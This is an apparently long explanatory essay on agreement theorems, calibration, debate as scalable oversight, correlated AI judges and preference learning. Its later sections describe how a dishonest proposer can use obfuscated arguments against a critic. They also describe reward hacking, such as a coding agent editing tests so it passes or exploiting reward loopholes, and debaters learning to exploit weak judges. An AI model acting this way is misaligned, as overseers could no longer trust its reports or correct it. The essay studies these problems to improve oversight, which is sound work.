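Before the first message, Alice only has to average f over her samples. After Bob replies, she must also know which of her sampled states would have led him to send that reply. She estimates what Bob would have expected in each one by sampling what he would think *she* might know. Each additional message adds another layer, forming a tree in which every sample has its own set of samples below it. With 1,000 branches at each point and 16 messages, the tree has about 10^48 samples.

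Aaronson's proof needs far more branches than that, because errors in the lower layers build up toward the top. For a conversation of R messages, the number of branches at each point is roughly a constant to the power R². The tree has R layers, so the total is roughly that constant to the power R³. R can be as large as 2/(δε²), so R³ can be as large as 8/(δ³ε⁶), which makes the amount of computation exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

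For ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is more than 2^36,864 calls, a number with about 11,000 digits. Aaronson says the procedure is impractical but conjectures that the exponent could fall to order 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). Many of the calls are needed because the agents can sample only from what they considered possible at the start, so they have to draw a huge number of states and keep the few that fit the conversation so far. Real agents can probably do better, since they have presumably had other conversations and learned to take them into account.

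### More calls than atoms in the universe

Nayebi extends the simulation to many objectives and to groups of humans and AI systems, who may take different amounts of time over each call. The agents can start with different priors. They first talk until they find a common one, which may take on the order of N²D messages for each objective, where D is the number of states. Every message adds a layer to the tree, so the computation required is exponential in D.

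For Alice's 20-feature value profile, N²D is about 4.2 million. With ε = 0.1 and at least 400 branches at each point, the bound on the number of samples has more than ten million digits. Yet she could state the profile in 20 bits, without any sampling. The bounded version also has the same gap as the proof for unlimited agents, who may never find a common prior by talking.

In Nayebi's numerical example, two agents have a common prior, so D does not affect the result. They have one objective, and the tolerances are very loose, with ε = δ = 1/2. The referee's permitted difference is also 1/2. The formula then gives about 10^(10^13.28) calls, a number with about 19 trillion digits. The estimated number of atoms in the universe, 4.8 × 10^79, has 80 digits.

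Most of the difference from Aaronson's figure comes from a looser count of messages. Nayebi's general formula allows 18,432 messages for this pair, while Aaronson's limit for two agents is 16, and the exponent grows with the cube of the number of messages. Perfect Bayesians who announced exact expectations would need at most two messages, because at these tolerances each message that leaves them in disagreement raises the average square of their expectations by more than 1/8, and the total rise can't exceed 1/4.

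Both figures are upper bounds for one way of imitating Bayesians, so another protocol could need far less computation. Nayebi proves a lower bound concerning rare states, but it applies only to protocols that use sampling trees.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

Collina and colleagues avoid the exponential cost by dropping the requirement that the agents pass for Bayesians. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, a human and a model work through many cases, such as a series of patients, and predict an outcome y between 0 and 1. Each case goes as follows:

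1. The human and the model each see their own information about the case.
2. The model announces a prediction.
3. The human announces a prediction in return.
4. They continue to take turns until the last two predictions differ by at most ε.
5. Both find out the actual outcome, and the next case begins.

Their predictions must satisfy *conversation calibration*. Among all cases in which the human has just predicted v′ and the model then predicts v in round k, the average outcome y must equal v. The same must hold for the human's replies to the model. For example, among patients for whom the model has just predicted 70% and the doctor replies with 50%, half must have the disease.

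The condition is manageable because it depends only on the last two predictions. If each prediction can take ten different values, there are 100 pairs to check in each round. A Bayesian's predictions would have to be right on average after every possible conversation, and there are ten billion possible conversations over ten rounds.

The proof of fast agreement uses squared error. Suppose the doctor says 30%, the model replies 70%, and 70% of such patients are ill. The average squared error is 0.37 for the doctor and 0.21 for the model. The improvement, 0.16, is the square of the gap between their estimates. So each round in which they differ by more than ε on at least a fraction δ of cases reduces the average error by at least δε². The error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, but it doesn't require a prior or a simulation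 of the other party's thinking.

However, nobody is perfectly calibrated after a few cases. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. If the human is calibrated to the same degree, the limit is 2/(δε²) rounds per case, once the two have seen on the order of 1/(δ³ε⁶) cases. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 2,000 rounds per case after a billion cases, ignoring constant factors. A billion is far more patients than any doctor will see, but in practice calibration may come much sooner than this worst-case bound.

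The quantity 1/(δ³ε⁶) also appears in Aaronson's bound, but there it is in the exponent. For ε = δ = 1/2, the three results compare as follows:

| Method | Limit on messages | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's simulation | 16 | calls: a number with about 11,000 digits |
| Nayebi's simulation, with a common prior | 18,432 | calls: a number with about 19 trillion digits |
| Conversation calibration (Collina and colleagues) | 16 per case | order of 512 past cases |

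The guarantees also differ. The guarantee for the simulations applies to a single conversation, which fails with probability δ under the agents' prior. The guarantee for conversation calibration applies to a long series of cases, and the parties may fail to agree quickly on a share δ of them.

### What calibration asks of the human

The doctor's answers must be right on average for each answer the model has just given. This doesn't require her to know what the model has learned or calculate what it would have said about other patients, but no algorithm can retrain her to achieve it. If she always moves halfway towards the model's number, she will usually fail to meet this requirement. She also needs to see the outcomes, which is easier for a disease than for the quality of a plan.

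If the parties exchange only their preferred treatments, calibration is checked for each pair of choices, so five treatments give 25 pairs to check in each round. With perfect calibration, the parties agree on all but a share δ of the cases within 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 rounds when the tolerances δ and ε are both 0.1. Naming only a treatment is easier for the doctor, but it can hide information that a probability would reveal.

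### When exchanging choices loses information

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example with three fair coin flips. Call them b₁, b₂ and b₃, each worth +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. They have to choose between two actions, and the probability that action 1 is the right one is

1/2 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. If they exchange probabilities, Alice starts with 0.70, because the terms that contain Bob's flip average to zero. Bob can work out b₁ from her number and answers 0.55. Alice can then work out b₂ and says 0.45, which is the exact probability, so they choose action 2.

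If they exchange only their preferred actions, Alice says "action 1". Bob is at 0.55, so he says "action 1" too. He would have said the same if b₂ were +1, so Alice learns nothing and repeats herself. In every case, their choice depends only on b₁. It is the wrong choice whenever b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, which happens a quarter of the time. The mistake is small here because the action they choose has a 45% chance of being right, compared with 55% for the other.

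Probabilities help only if the listener can interpret them. Suppose Bob exaggerates his agreement with Alice. After she says 0.70, he says 0.72 when he means 0.55, and 0.96 when he means 0.85. Alice knows that an honest Bob would say either 0.55 or 0.85. Since 0.72 is closer to 0.85, she draws the wrong conclusion about his flip. A record of past conversations would show that action 1 was right 55% of the time when she said 0.70 and he said 0.72. Software could learn from this record to replace his 0.72 with 0.55. Shi and colleagues call this *post-hoc calibration* and prove that it recovers the exact probabilities in their example.

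### Two agents in a maze

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on 6-by-6 mazes, each with a single correct path. Two agents each saw a different half of the squares. They exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and one wrong move ended the attempt.

Small neural networks trained for the task solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. In one hard position, the first agent gave 49% to "right" and 39% to "down", the correct move. The second agent replied with 89% for "down", and the first then raised its own probability for "down" to 99%. When the researchers distorted the messages to make them overconfident and too close to the previous speaker's, performance fell sharply. Recalibrating the messages based on both agents' latest messages recovered nearly all of the loss.

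Shi and colleagues then tested four of OpenAI's general-purpose language models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano) on 30 mazes, with ten attempts each. Asking the models to state probabilities worked no better than having them exchange moves, except for a small improvement with GPT-4.1-mini. After the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities using data from 100 other mazes, the average success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

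Part of this improvement may have little to do with sharing information. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a crude correction that replaced any preference for up or left with equal odds on down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this correction worked about as well as recalibration. For GPT-5, recalibration worked somewhat better, which suggests the model could make some use of the more precise probabilities.

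Sending more information did not help either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when each agent received the other's full response, though GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% when it worked alone with the whole map. None of the four models is among the strongest now available, so stronger models may handle long messages better.

### Whether language models update as Bayesians

The agreement theorems also assume that each agent has a definite expectation to report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how a model would respond to new prompts. It found that describing highly capable models as having beliefs in this sense is useful, and that more capable models are generally more predictable.

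A model may have beliefs and still revise them badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first looked for incoherent probabilities by constructing *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For instance, someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative would pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. The paper then tested how the models updated their beliefs, using games of Twenty Questions and an invented science of proteins whose classes and experiments the models could not have seen in training.

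The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated without reasoning. When modern models could reason before updating, they calculated posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. A current model can therefore write a program to do part of the computation that worried Hanson and Aaronson. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior. In a conversation about Alice's values, the model would have to find its own prior and work out what her answers imply.

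Other tests are less encouraging. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence over several conversation turns. Better inference of a hidden quantity did not reliably lead to better predictions of outcomes that depended on it. In one task, the evidence came through a simulated user's persona, so the model had to infer both what was true and how that user described things, much as it would with a person's ratings. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian ones, but that all the models deviated from Bayes' rule even when prompted to follow it.

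*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares participants' final beliefs with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, and finds that GPT-4o and Claude deviate only slightly, about as much as people do. The test seems fairly easy for the models, because in one of the studies 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that they treated the evidence as impossible under the alternative. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 1 whatever the prior, so these answers are little help in judging how well a model weighs uncertain evidence.

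### Debate between copies of one model

Language models also often give a sampled answer, whereas the agents in the theorems give an expectation. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, models them as *posterior samplers*, which draw a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act on it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use a similar idea to analyse *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again.

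In Choi and colleagues' analysis, each agent gives a weight to every possible answer and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It then adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that chose it. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. If three of them answer correctly, which is the average, the weights become 9 and 6 and the belief stays at 60%. The belief rises if more than three are right and falls if fewer are, but these changes cancel out on average. Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. A majority vote among five such agents does better and is right 68% of the time.

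Majority voting also beat debate on average when five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were tested on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, a majority vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. On arithmetic, voting reached 99%, but when every copy read all the others' answers, accuracy was 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three. Debate beat voting on some of the other benchmarks.

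This martingale differs from the one in Aaronson's proof. There, Alice can't predict which way her opinion will move, but her probability for the *true* answer still rises on average when she learns something relevant. In Choi and colleagues' model, it doesn't rise on average, because the copies have no separate evidence to share. We can therefore infer little from this result about a doctor and a diagnostic model, or about two agents who each see half of a maze.

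Debate can improve on this if the agents have some indication of who is right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer rises on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be correct. In the example, counting three right answers 1.5 times each and two wrong ones once each would raise belief from 60% to about 64%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the weighting would make no difference on average. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents whose training has made them better at criticising the answers they read.

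## What the results imply for overseeing AI systems

Suppose an AI system prepares a company's accounts from a million transactions and reports the final balance. If the accountant responsible for the accounts exchanged estimates of the balance with the AI until they agreed, she would just end up with the AI's figure, because she knows almost nothing about the accounts that the AI doesn't. She has time to read perhaps a few dozen transactions, so she needs to know which ones to read.

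In *debate*, one method of scalable oversight, a second AI tries to show her where the first went wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side can win only if the other loses. (Multi-agent debate, by contrast, has no judge.)

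If one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday, the other may reply that Bali is better. The first answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller hears only this line of argument, not the other things the AIs could have said about either place.

Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as a question for experiments. In their small test, a program given only six pixels of each handwritten digit recognised 59.4% of digits without debate and 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

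### How little the judge has to read

Suppose the first AI, the proposer, writes down the running balance after every transaction. If the final balance is wrong, at least one running balance doesn't follow from the one before. The second AI, the critic, identifies a line where this happens, and the accountant checks one addition. Identifying one line among a million takes 20 bits.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, apply this idea to any computation. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. A computation consists of gates, each with two inputs and one output. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the critic points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes

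log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

For a trillion gates, that is 43 bits.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. This is because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can look in at most 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. Choosing the bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

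Debate can settle some problems that would take far longer to solve than any computer could run. In a debate about how many primes there are in a range of about a million numbers, for example, the proposer states the totals for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. After 20 steps, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, debates of manageable length can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for all these problems, the judge needs to read only order log n bits.

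One paper on debate concludes that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries" from the judge, however complex the problem. That figure is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on how much computation it takes to check the debate, but even if checking takes a circuit of a trillion gates, the judge reads at most 43 bits.

These results measure only how much the judge reads, though the debaters may have to write a trillion values. They also assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the wrong gate.

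### When the critic cannot find the mistake

A dishonest proposer can exploit a critic with limited computing power. Suppose the proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both AIs can quickly test that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The critic therefore knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, after it had come up in experiments.

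*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the proposer to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument. If people always give the same answer to the same question, a fixed number is enough. If their answers vary, the number is of order K², where K measures how much small changes in their judgements can affect the final answer. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most 0.001, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than 0.001K.

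For example, a proposer AI that reviews studies of caffeine and learning might predict that three quarters of people would consider a study flawed. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who consider it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol tests for an error of 1/600 in such a prediction, and its formula gives about 20 million judgements. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

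*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the critic estimate the probability that each claim is true, so it doesn't have to find the mistake or read a complete argument. If one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which, the critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The proposer's reward is proportional to the critic's error on that claim. It will probably pick a true claim, where the error is only 0.1, so obfuscation earns it very little. A human judges only in the last round.

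The critic needs more computing power than the proposer, and the bound on how much more contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. An honest proposer also needs a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its claims. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

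*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Suppose a conclusion holds if most published studies support it, and the proposer says that two thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those it counted as supportive. A critic who picks a study at random from those counted as supportive has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim, without knowing which claims are false.

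If the proposer says that 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, a single false claim could change the outcome. The critic may object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses. This rule also rejects some true conclusions that exactly 50 of the 99 studies really do support.

The *sensitivity* s of an argument is a measure of how easily a few false claims can change its conclusion. It is 4 in the case of two thirds, and the critic can always choose a claim in such a way that the chance of hitting a false one is at least 1/s. Each claim may rest on further claims, and the debate continues down d levels until it reaches something that a person can judge. The chance of catching a lie is then at least 1/s^d. If each claim rests on 99 others and s = 4, the numbers are as follows:

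| Levels | Basic claims in the whole argument | Chance that one debate catches the lie, at least | Debates needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 147 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 2,357 |

Each debate takes one human judgement. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements. For three levels at this sensitivity, any method that is right 90% of the time needs at least 52 judgements.

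How much work the judge must do therefore depends on whether the critic can find the mistake. With three levels, a critic who knows which basic claim is false can name it in 20 bits, and the judge checks only that claim. If the critic doesn't know, the judge may have to check 147 claims.

When every step of an argument has to be right, random checks are no better than reading everything, because the argument's sensitivity equals its number of steps. Most mathematical proofs and much software are like this. Debate about them requires a critic who can find errors, but no such critic is needed when many independent studies support a conclusion.

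### What replaces the common prior and honesty

Debaters don't need to share a prior, and either may lie, but each has an incentive to expose the other's lies. Unlike cheap talk, a debate ends with a claim the judge can check.

Some shared knowledge is still necessary. In doubly-efficient debate, both AIs must be able to predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect models to learn this during training.

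The judge must also be right about the final claim. Even rare mistakes can be serious, because the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. If a judge is wrong about one question in 10,000, a dishonest proposer can look for an argument that leads to that question. As of 2023, it was an open problem whether debate can tolerate wrong answers to some questions.

Nayebi treats debate as a special case of the agreement framework, in which two debaters must agree exactly (ε = δ = 0) and this requirement replaces the judge. We can write the answer to a question as f, and two honest debaters who both know the answer will agree on f.

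But two AIs can agree on a wrong answer. If both say that a number is prime when it isn't, they meet Nayebi's criterion, although a judge who saw one of its factors would reject their answer. A judge can also reach the right verdict when the debaters never agree. The framework can describe the result of a successful debate, but it leaves out the judge and the rivalry that produce it.

The communication bounds don't carry over to debate either. Nayebi counts the bits that the agents send each other. In a debate, that could be a trillion bits even if the judge reads only 43. A large lower bound on the communication needed for agreement therefore does not show that debate would take much of a person's time.

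### How well real judges do

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

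Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one of the two claims, whether or not it was true, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among people who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks.

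Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. It made no significant difference for most of the other models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The study compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed.

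In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points. Judges in those pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them, though this explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

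Neither experiment tests the theoretical counts of bits or judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. Judges can also fail to recognise a flaw when someone points it out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether one side can use rhetoric to gain an advantage over human judges, even when the question has a known correct answer.

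### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure that designers reward without doing what they wanted. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that its program always passes. Nayebi argues that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because people and AI systems can examine only a limited number of cases.

The argument rests on a sampling bound. Nayebi proves that if two agents' priors differ by only ν, and only in rare states, and they use sampling trees, they may need at least order 1/ν samples before they send their first message.

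Suppose the accounting AI mishandles one transaction in 10,000. If the accountant checks 10,000 at random, she has a 37% chance of seeing none of the errors, and it takes about 30,000 checks to reduce that chance to 5%. In Nayebi's result, the number of samples grows exponentially with D, the number of states, because Nayebi makes the rare states exponentially rare. With 1,000 states, their probability would be about 1 in 10^434, so they would almost certainly never come up by chance.

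But a mistake that is so hard to find by sampling also does little harm on average. If f runs from 0 to 1, getting one case in 10,000 wrong lowers its average by at most 0.0001. The bound implies reward hacking only if optimisation pushes the AI into the states that nobody has checked, and Nayebi's AAAI paper doesn't establish that it does.

For optimisation to have that effect, the reward must be too high in the rare state, and the AI must be able to bring that state about and must do so during training. An AI that tries things at random faces the same odds as the accountant, but it may get many more tries. In a million training attempts, it would come across a one-in-10,000 loophole about 100 times, while a person who checks 1,000 of those attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If the loophole earns extra reward each time, training will make the AI use it more often. An AI that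 can work out how its reward is calculated may find the loophole without relying on chance.

Li and colleagues note that AI systems often learn to cheat when their programming environments are even slightly misconfigured, and that in some cases they have then become dishonest in unrelated tasks. So the missing premise is often true, but it doesn't follow from the sampling bound.

Reward hacking is also easier to detect once it becomes common. If the AI uses the loophole in one case out of ten, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of including an example, though the person checking must still recognise it. Designers who keep sampling what the AI currently does could therefore correct problems they would miss if they only set the reward once. Continued sampling is much less useful against an action that the AI needs to take only once, such as deleting all of a company's records.

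The bound also doesn't apply to a critic who already knows where the problem is. Such a critic can name one case out of 10,000 with 14 bits. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with training on ordinary AI feedback. But in another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI judging them.

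### Checking the most dangerous cases

Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the "safety-critical slices" of the state space instead of covering all of it evenly. This is sensible whether or not reward hacking is inevitable. Suppose the accountant suspects that the most damaging errors involve payments to new suppliers, which make up 1% of transactions. If all the errors are there, one in 100 of these payments is wrong, and she needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with about 30,000 if she checks all transactions at random.

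But she has to know where to look. If the errors are in the payroll, she won't find them by checking payments to suppliers, no matter how many she examines. Nayebi suggests adversarial sampling, a deliberate search for cases where the AI fails. This gives a critic much the same job as in debate.

Concentrating the checks on some areas can also shift the problem to others. If training penalises mistakes only in supplier payments, the AI is still rewarded for exploiting a loophole in the payroll. It is therefore worth keeping some random checks of everything else, since they can reveal that exploiting a loophole has become common in an area nobody considered dangerous.

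### What agreement among AI judges is worth

Developers can check more cases by using AI judges, and may feel safer if several judges agree. But that agreement is weaker evidence if the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 86%. If they always err on the same questions, it is 80%, the same as for one judge alone.

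A similar calculation works for any number of judges who each give a numerical estimate. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as that. The n judges are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | 3 judges count as | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as |
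|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of judges can never exceed 1/ρ, so when the correlation ρ is 0.5, a thousand judges count as fewer than two independent ones. The formula applies only to errors that average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

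Repeated answers from one model are especially likely to share errors. Their agreement may reflect what the model tends to say rather than what is true (Chang and Chang, 2026, *TRACE*).

Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges and found that the larger panels were not significantly more accurate. They had used prompts to give each judge a true or false belief about the topic, and judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in half of the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. Majority votes were therefore likely to be right about half the time whatever the panel's size, so the result is weak evidence about correlation between judges.

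In their experiments on discussion, panels of seven judges with a mix of models and personas raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing their verdicts. Panels of copies of one model did not improve, and when three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. The judges reached agreement mainly because those in the minority gave in, whether or not the majority was right.

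Human judges also gained nothing more from discussing a debate after reading it. They did best when the researchers combined their separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones. These combined verdicts were right 65.3% of the time.

An overseer should therefore collect each judge's verdict before the judges see one another's. The overseer can then use questions with known answers to measure how far their errors overlap. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of these questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If they are instead both wrong on the same 12%, the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

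## How many answers preference learning needs

Developers mostly use *preference learning*, which infers what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, instead of holding an agreement conversation with the people whose values a model should follow. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to score the chosen replies higher, and developers then train the language model to write replies that score well.

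Nayebi counts these comparisons as messages. Almost all the information goes from Alice to Rob, because he learns about her values from her answers and only tells her what to compare. This makes the information fairly easy to count.

### How much one comparison reveals

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less if Alice sometimes picks the reply that suits her less. If she picks the right one with probability p, each answer carries at most

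1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.75, that is 0.19 bits. Alice's profile of 20 yes-or-no features contains 20 bits, so Rob needs at least about 106 such answers to be nearly sure of it.

| How often Alice is right | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed for 20 bits, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 689 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | about 2,770 |

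The calculation assumes that all the profiles are equally likely at the start, that Alice's profile doesn't change, that her mistakes are independent and that Rob knows how often she makes them. Rob could get close to the minimum only by asking questions that keep splitting the remaining profiles into two equally likely halves. The earlier method of repeating each question takes 820 answers. If Alice misreads a question the same way every time, repeating it doesn't help.

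In practice, some comparisons are much harder than others. Most reward models therefore use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two replies have scores r₁ and r₂, Alice picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

She picks at random if the two replies have equal scores. She has a 75% chance of picking the better reply if its score is 1.1 higher, and a 95% chance if it is 3 higher.

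### How many comparisons developers collect

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 human comparisons. These carried at most 900 bits, or 170 if people were right 75% of the time. So little information was enough because people only had to indicate which attempts looked more like a backflip. The robot learned how to move its joints by trial and error.

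Training a reward model for a language model often takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the sizes of some datasets used in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). Some are smaller than the original datasets because the researchers filtered them.

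| Dataset | People | Labels | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of Reddit summaries (TLDR) | 40 | about 160,000 | 4,000 |
| Toxicity ratings (DICES) | 160 | 65,000 | 406 |
| American opinion polls (OpinionQA) | about 10,000 | 731,000 | 73 |
| Hate speech ratings | 864 | 37,000 | 43 |
| Chats with 21 language models (PRISM) | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | 5 conversations |

A large dataset can come from very few people. The Reddit dataset has enough labels to study each of its 40 workers closely, but it reveals little about anyone else. PRISM covers people from 75 countries but has only a few conversations with each person.

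### Why the number of dimensions matters

*Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose d numbers, such as length and formality, describe each reply, and Alice's score for a reply is a weighted sum of them. Rob then has to learn d weights. Each answer gives information about only one combination of the weights, so he needs more answers when d is larger. With n answers, the average squared error in the score differences predicted by a standard statistical fit is about 4d/n if the replies are close in quality, and larger if they aren't.

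Suppose Rob can accept a typical error of 0.5, which would turn a true 50% chance into a prediction of 62%. Reaching that accuracy takes about 96 comparisons with six dimensions. The reward model that LoRe builds on represents each reply with 4,096 numbers, and learning a separate weight for each would take about 65,500 comparisons. In both cases, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

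Shenfeld and colleagues use a guarantee that holds even when earlier answers determine the next question. After t answers, with probability at least 1 − δ, Alice's true weights lie within a distance of order d log(t/δ) from the estimate, in units that shrink as informative answers accumulate. Computing with this guarantee is too slow, so they use a looser one with an extra factor of e^d, about 400 for six dimensions. The factor doesn't affect the choice of the next question, and the method works well in practice, so a better proof might give a much smaller bound.

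### Learning about a new person from a few answers

Recent methods need only a few answers from each new person because they assume that people differ along only a few dimensions. They learn these dimensions from many people, then estimate only the new person's weight on each one.

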